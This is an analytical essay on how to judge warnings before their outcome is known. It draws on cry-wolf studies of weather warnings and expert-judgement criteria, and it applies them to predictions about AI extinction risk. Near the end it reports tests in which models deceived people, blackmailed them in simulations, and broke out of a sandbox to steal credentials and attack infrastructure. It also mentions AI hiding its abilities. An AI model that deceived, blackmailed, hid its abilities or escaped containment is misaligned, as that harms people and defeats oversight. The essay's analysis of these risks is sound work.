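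| Study | People surveyed | Did the county's real false-alarm rate predict whether people protected themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* | 804 residents of counties with recent warnings | Yes |
| Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?* | 4,162 residents of southeastern states, in four surveys | No |

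In both studies, the actual false alarm rate was unrelated to how common people thought false alarms were. It would be odd if people had learned to distrust warnings from a rate they had not noticed. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that the statistics don't account for. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. About 30% of the participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false, so a strong effect of false alarms should have been visible.

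### Stating the probability

An experiment can control the number of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. The analysis covered 354 students, who each made 60 decisions. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised some students to salt whenever that chance was at least 10%, and others at 20%, 30% or 40%. The share of its warnings that were false alarms ranged from 68% in the 10% group to 53% in the 40% group. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of freezing.

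Students who received advice at the correct 20% threshold made decisions with an average expected cost of $1,050. Those who also saw the probability averaged $991. Perfect use of the advice would have cost $920, so showing the probability removed about 45% of the avoidable cost. The difference between the groups was about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect for a psychology experiment. The students who saw probabilities also followed the advice more often.

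Raising the threshold to 30% without showing the probability saved only $16 per decision, which could easily be due to chance. At 40%, students trusted the advice more but followed it less, perhaps because it missed many freezing nights. However, the experiment is a fairly weak test of the cry-wolf effect, because more than half of the alarms were false even in the group with the fewest false alarms.

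In an earlier version of the game, when the chance of frost was between about 17% and 23%, high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. They apparently took a low number as reassurance. Someone who warns of a 10% danger faces the same problem, and should probably explain why 10% is enough to justify acting. In the salting game, students did best when they had both the advice and the number.

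### How far weather resembles AI

LeClerc's students learned the outcome after every decision, and a resident of a tornado-prone county may hear several warnings a year. Hubinger's warning has a ten-year deadline, so people can't learn from experience whether to trust warnings of that kind. A family can also shelter from a tornado on its own, whereas a ban on training more capable AI would need governments to agree and companies to obey.

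Long deadlines don't necessarily protect a warning from the cry-wolf effect. Many newspaper readers saw Hubinger's 10% estimate with the wrong deadline, 2030. If the harm hasn't happened by 2031, some of them may count his warning as a false alarm. Lost trust can also be hard to regain. In another of LeClerc's experiments, students who first received a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

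The weather evidence should therefore apply best to AI warnings that resemble weather warnings, such as an alert that a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers this year. People could learn within months whether such attacks had happened, and a hospital could update its software without waiting for a treaty. Officials who issue many of these alerts could publish a probability with each one, then check how often the attacks occurred and whether hospitals were still acting on the alerts.

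## Criteria for judging a prediction before its outcome is known

People can't check Elon Musk's or Evan Hubinger's predictions within months, so they have to judge them by their wording, the reasons given and what they know about the speaker. They are judging whether a prediction is well grounded, which is separate from whether it will come true. Several writers have proposed criteria for this.

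### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy, two former White House security officials, call experts "Cassandras" when they correctly predict a catastrophe but others ignore them, after the woman in Greek myth who foresaw disasters but was not believed. One is Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges and concluded that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina. Clarke and Eddy used such cases to build a "Cassandra Coefficient" with four components and 24 factors. According to The Washington Times (2017), the user scores each component as high, medium, low or absent.

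| Component | Factors, in plain words |
|---|---|
| The warning | The disaster has never happened before, is too big to take in, or sounds outlandish. Experts wrongly agree that there is no danger, or everyone overlooks something obvious. Someone could still do something about it. |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible. They have other plans, dislike the remedy on principle, find the subject too complex, lack courage, settle for half measures, or fail to notice what is unusual. |
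| The person warning | A proven technical expert who relies on data, questions accepted views, thinks differently from colleagues and feels personally responsible. Often anxious and off-putting. |
| The critics | They have a stake in the accepted view, lack expertise, hesitate to speak before the science is certain, or say that now is not the time. |

Most of these factors explain why people ignore a warning, not whether it is true. Someone who predicts that the Moon will explode next year is also describing an outlandish, unprecedented disaster to officials with other plans. Expertise and reliance on data are more useful for judging whether a warning is true. Clarke stressed both in a talk described in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, and added that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and say "prove me wrong". This is a good test for warnings about levees, because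 another engineer can rerun the model, but a weaker one for warnings about superintelligence, where a bad argument may survive because nobody can examine a superintelligence yet.

The bigger problem is that Clarke and Eddy derived their factors mainly from people who turned out to be right. Suppose 80% of the neglected experts who were right relied on data, but so did 60% of those who were wrong. Learning that a warner relies on data would then raise the odds that the warner is right by only a third. Similarly, a reader commenting on Clarke's essay *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette wrote that they could start a blog for every major city, predict an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few.

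An investor's *Book review* (2018) applied all 24 factors to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which the book counts as a success. Ten factors supported the warnings, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear. The reviewer concluded that someone following the book's advice would have given the warnings fairly low priority. For other cases, including warnings in the late 1990s about Al Qaeda's plans, the result was an inconclusive "maybe".

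Clarke and Eddy also ask whether Eliezer Yudkowsky is a modern Cassandra. Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence for many years and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Many of the factors that explain why warnings are ignored apply to his, since the disaster he fears is unprecedented and they call him "a divisive figure". But his case rests more on argument than on data. Clarke and Eddy also overstate his support among experts, claiming that nearly all of them expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years. According to *Book review*, fewer than half did.

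### When experts tend to judge well

Armstrong and Sotala instead asked whether experts can do a given task well. They compiled ten pairs of good and bad conditions for expert performance from psychological research. They thought AI timelines clearly met only one of the good conditions, the expectation of some errors. The last column below shows how each pair applies in 2026 to predicted dates for human-level AI.

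| Experts tend to do well when | They tend to do badly when | Dates for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | It keeps changing | Bad. The leading systems change within months. |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Mixed. The date depends on machines and on what investors and governments do. |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree | Bad. They define human-level AI differently. |
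| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable | Mixed. Computing power grows steadily, but new ideas do not arrive on schedule. |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | Good. Nobody expects an exact date. |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | Bad. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. |
| They get feedback | They get none | Bad for the final date, better for next year's test scores. |
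| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only impressions | Mixed. Researchers can measure what AI does now, but not how far it has to go. |
| They can split the problem into parts | They cannot | Fairly good. They can estimate chips, money and methods separately. |
| They commonly use decision aids | Such aids are rare | Mixed. Forecasters have models, but no model has a long record. |

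Another judge could rate several of these factors one step higher or lower, but could hardly change the rating for feedback, which Armstrong and Sotala consider among the most important. Experts can improve the conditions for their judgement by breaking the problem into parts and practising on related questions that will be resolved soon. None of this favours early dates over late ones, because a sceptic who is sure that human-level AI is a century away is judging under the same poor conditions.

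### Wording and numbers

Checkable terms and a deadline let others prove a speaker wrong. Carlini's complaint about vague claims also applies to sceptics who say that AI can never reason but don't name a contest it will never win. But a deadline doesn't show that a prediction is well grounded. The villager who dreamed of a flood gave one, while Lucy Deane's 1898 warning about asbestos was right even though she didn't name a year. Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away. That range is hard to score, but it is more honest than a precise year he didn't believe in.

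Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that the people who warn of extinction don't define their terms. He calculates risk as

R = H × E × V

where H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that is. In his view "AI" is too imprecise to serve as the hazard, and he asks what a "similarly bad" outcome to extinction could be. This is a fair complaint, and it applies to many of the published figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of extinction alongside Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Most of humanity could survive the outcome Amodei describes.

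A stated probability lets a forecast be scored, but it can also make a guess look like a measurement. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Axios adds that people inside an AI company can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

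Gold is right about how people hear the number. But if Hubinger had written only that AI "could kill all humans", readers would have supplied their own numbers, and the claim would have been no better supported. People who give such figures would help more by also explaining what they are based on and how far off the figures could be.

### Reasons, and what would change them

When a prediction spells out its mechanism, other people can check each step, and good detail is probably the best sign that a warning has grounds. But detail also makes a weak story persuasive, even though each additional step it requires lowers its probability. If a catastrophe needs five things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the catastrophe has a 33% chance. The forecast that burning oil wells in Kuwait would ruin Asian harvests failed because one step was wrong.

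A disaster is more likely if several routes lead to it. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one leads to the disaster. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, mentions a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone. If most such routes require AI far more capable than today's, they are not independent, and a long list of them raises the probability less than it seems to.

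In past audits of technology forecasts, predictions that extended a trend had a decent record. Armstrong and Sotala add that this method works for "grind", which is progress that comes from steady work and money, but not for insight. A project manager can often estimate how long someone else's project will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will prove a famous conjecture. So anyone who predicts human-level AI from growing computing power has to show that no new insight is needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that many people skip this step.

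They also suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test fairly well, because it seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophes. A trend in AI spending is probably more fragile, since a handful of companies could reverse it.

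A speaker can also name events before the deadline that would change his mind. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose that groups of experts draw causal diagrams to find early signs of transformative progress in AI. Such signs test a prediction only if their absence counts too. If an AI escaping its developers would raise the speaker's estimate, a period without an escape must lower it, at least slightly. Someone who is alarmed by an escape, and also by its absence because the AI may be hiding its abilities, has not named a sign. The same goes for a sceptic who dismisses every new ability as mere software.

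### Records and expertise

Revisions count in a forecaster's favour if they follow evidence rather than fashion, and they should sometimes go in each direction. Gowers, who used to worry more about climate change, began reading seriously about extinction after Tsimerman asked him to advise a new institute for AI safety. Another mathematician gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner, and he learned disturbing details of the attack on Hugging Face. Of these events, only the attack is evidence about AI, although the book's arguments might be good.

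A track record is useful to the extent that the old questions resemble the new one. Correct forecasts of AI test scores are good evidence about someone's next test-score forecast but, as the results of the 2022 tournament suggested, poor evidence about their estimate of extinction risk. Similarly, a record of wrong dates is more reason to distrust a speaker's next date than their account of a danger.

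Expertise helps less when experts disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania asks what a non-expert can do with the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, in which a quarter put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. A reader can't use the survey to decide between 1% and 25%, but it refutes the claim that people in the field regard the danger as absurd. Armstrong and Sotala would say that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions don't come from the training, which goes a little too far.

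Gowers describes a method for outsiders that treats an argument as a set of layers. The objections that occur to everyone are at the bottom, the usual replies are above them, and the answers to those replies come next. In January 2025 he recorded a conversation with Yudkowsky in which his main objection was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. A common reply is that a chess program defends its king without wanting anything in the human sense. A critic may have an answer to that, but a critic who raises only the first objection has not yet engaged with the case. Having a reply to every objection proves little on its own, since astrologers have replies too.

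### Motives

Critics say AI companies advertise their products by warning about them, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and that may appeal to investors. Benthall points out that the latest warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Marx advises caution about the industry's account of where its technology is heading. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or marketing by fear, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

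The best evidence against this charge comes from people who lost something by speaking. Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has a financial interest in OpenAI, where he owns shares, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Mills notes that researchers who had earlier left Google over safety had worked there for years, presumably long enough to secure their shares, so their departures are weaker evidence of what they were willing to give up.

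Tsimerman announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Gowers reports that Tsimerman also saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed, so the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks.

The companies' own behaviour is harder to interpret. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a share sale in 2026 and gave safety as the main reason. A company that warned of danger only to attract investors would be unlikely to delay a sale. But the newspaper says OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway, and Anthropic went on preparing its own sale. In a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, Coxon claims that many executives sound milder in the press than in private.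 If so, they are playing down the danger in public rather than advertising it, though outsiders have only his word and that of his colleagues. The warnings have also had results that a company would not seek from marketing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger when he called for an international treaty on AI, according to Gaydio.

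Motive matters when a listener has to take someone's word. Suppose a safety researcher would warn the public 60% of the time if his colleagues were seriously worried, and 10% of the time if they were not. His warning would then be evidence that they are worried, because it is six times as likely if they are. If his employer wanted such warnings for publicity, he might give one 60% of the time in either case. His warning would then be no evidence of whether his colleagues are worried, and it would not be evidence that AI is safe either.

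Listeners can check an argument themselves. A roofer who says that a roof leaks stands to gain from the repair, but the owner can check the attic for water. Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether a non-expert's prediction would be more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If it would, the reader is judging the speaker rather than the argument.

Much of the case for danger mixes testimony with argument. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who says internal results made him more confident that AI progress could lead to recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't examine those results, so it is fair to question his motives.

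People who make sacrifices for a prediction show that they believe it, but they can still be wrong, as were the members of doomsday sects who gave away their homes. Sceptics can have financial interests too, since many people would lose money if governments restricted AI. *Book review* describes the gene-editing warnings in Clarke and Eddy's book as Hollywood fantasy, and discloses that the reviewer owns shares in gene-editing companies. The shareholding is a reason to check the criticism, which may still be right.

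### Tone and strangeness

Critics often mention how frightened a speaker sounds or how much his prediction resembles a film, but both are weak grounds for judging the prediction. Clarke observed at MIT that experts become agitated when people ignore them, so a speaker's agitation may be a result of being ignored. Tone does affect whom people listen to. Many people warned that Japan's tsunami defences were inadequate, and at least one persuaded the owners of a nuclear site to protect it. The reviewer of Clarke and Eddy's book could find no difference between him and the others, except that he was perhaps more confident or louder.

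How strange a prediction sounds depends mostly on what the listener is used to, though strangeness may justify asking for more evidence. Persuasion calls the escape of a superintelligence a familiar theme of science fiction, and Marx compares it to the plot of a blockbuster. But H.G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914.

Sounding strange isn't a point in a warning's favour. Ethics Unwrapped discusses a chapter in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people have often played down catastrophic risks, citing the Titanic and Chernobyl. Ships had sunk many times before 1912, so the Titanic is an odd example of an unthinkable disaster. Any such list also leaves out the strange warnings that people were right to ignore.

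### Three statements

The table applies the eight stronger criteria to Musk's July 2026 date for AI surpassing all humans combined, Hubinger's estimate, and the Persuasion article that calls each pillar of the case for runaway superintelligence "mostly or entirely false".

| Criterion | Musk: within five years, so by about mid-2031 | Hubinger: more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Persuasion: the case for runaway superintelligence is false |
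|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable terms and deadline | Deadline clear, terms not | Mostly met, though the cause could be disputed | Not met |
| Stated probability | Not met for this date | Partly met, as a lower bound | Not met, despite strong words |
| Mechanism or trend | Weak. More computing power does not by itself make AI smarter than humanity | Partly met. AI builds better AI, but his posts do not explain how everyone dies | Met, with reasons that readers can test |
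| Signs that would change his mind | None given | None given | None given |
| Revisions that follow evidence | Poor. The date has moved later without explanation | Too little to judge | Too little to judge |
| Record on similar questions | Poor. His earlier dates for AI passing any one person failed | None on extinction, as for everyone | None on extinction, as for everyone |
| Expertise | Some, as head of an AI company | Strong on how models misbehave, weak on how populations die | Long experience of programming, which bears on part of the argument |
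| Independence from gain | Poor | Poor, though the post may have hurt his employer | Matters little, because the argument does not depend on trust |

Persuasion does best on reasons. It argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement like beauty, that almost every process of improvement levels off, and that AI will not form goals of its own. The point about intelligence is a good objection to Musk's claim but a weaker one to Hubinger's, because a system that was very good at breaking into computers could be dangerous even if no one could rank its intelligence. Improvement probably levels off eventually, but that could be far above human ability.

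Financial Express describes tests by Anthropic in which models deceived people and, in simulations, blackmailed them. One model broke out of a simulated sandbox (a closed test environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to finish its assigned task. It used harmful means to pursue a goal that people had set, in a test built to study such behaviour. This weakens the claim that AI is safe if it forms no goals of its own, but it doesn't show that a system would decide to exterminate anyone.

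Two fair judges could still disagree about several cells. Musk's terms would pass if he meant only computing power, as one of his earlier remarks suggests. One judge may credit Hubinger's expertise, thinking that people inside the companies have seen evidence the public has not, while another may give no credit for evidence that outsiders cannot check.

Judges could differ most about Hubinger's mechanism, because his posts don't explain how superintelligence would lead to extinction and judges have to fill in that step themselves. One way to do so is to compare AI to a rival species. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected cases of competition between species, including island birds that lost out to invading mammals. The estimated share of species that went extinct ranged from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%. A judge who accepts the comparison will find 10% unremarkable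 if superintelligence is likely within the decade, while one who thinks of AI as a tool will want Hubinger to explain how a tool could kill its users.
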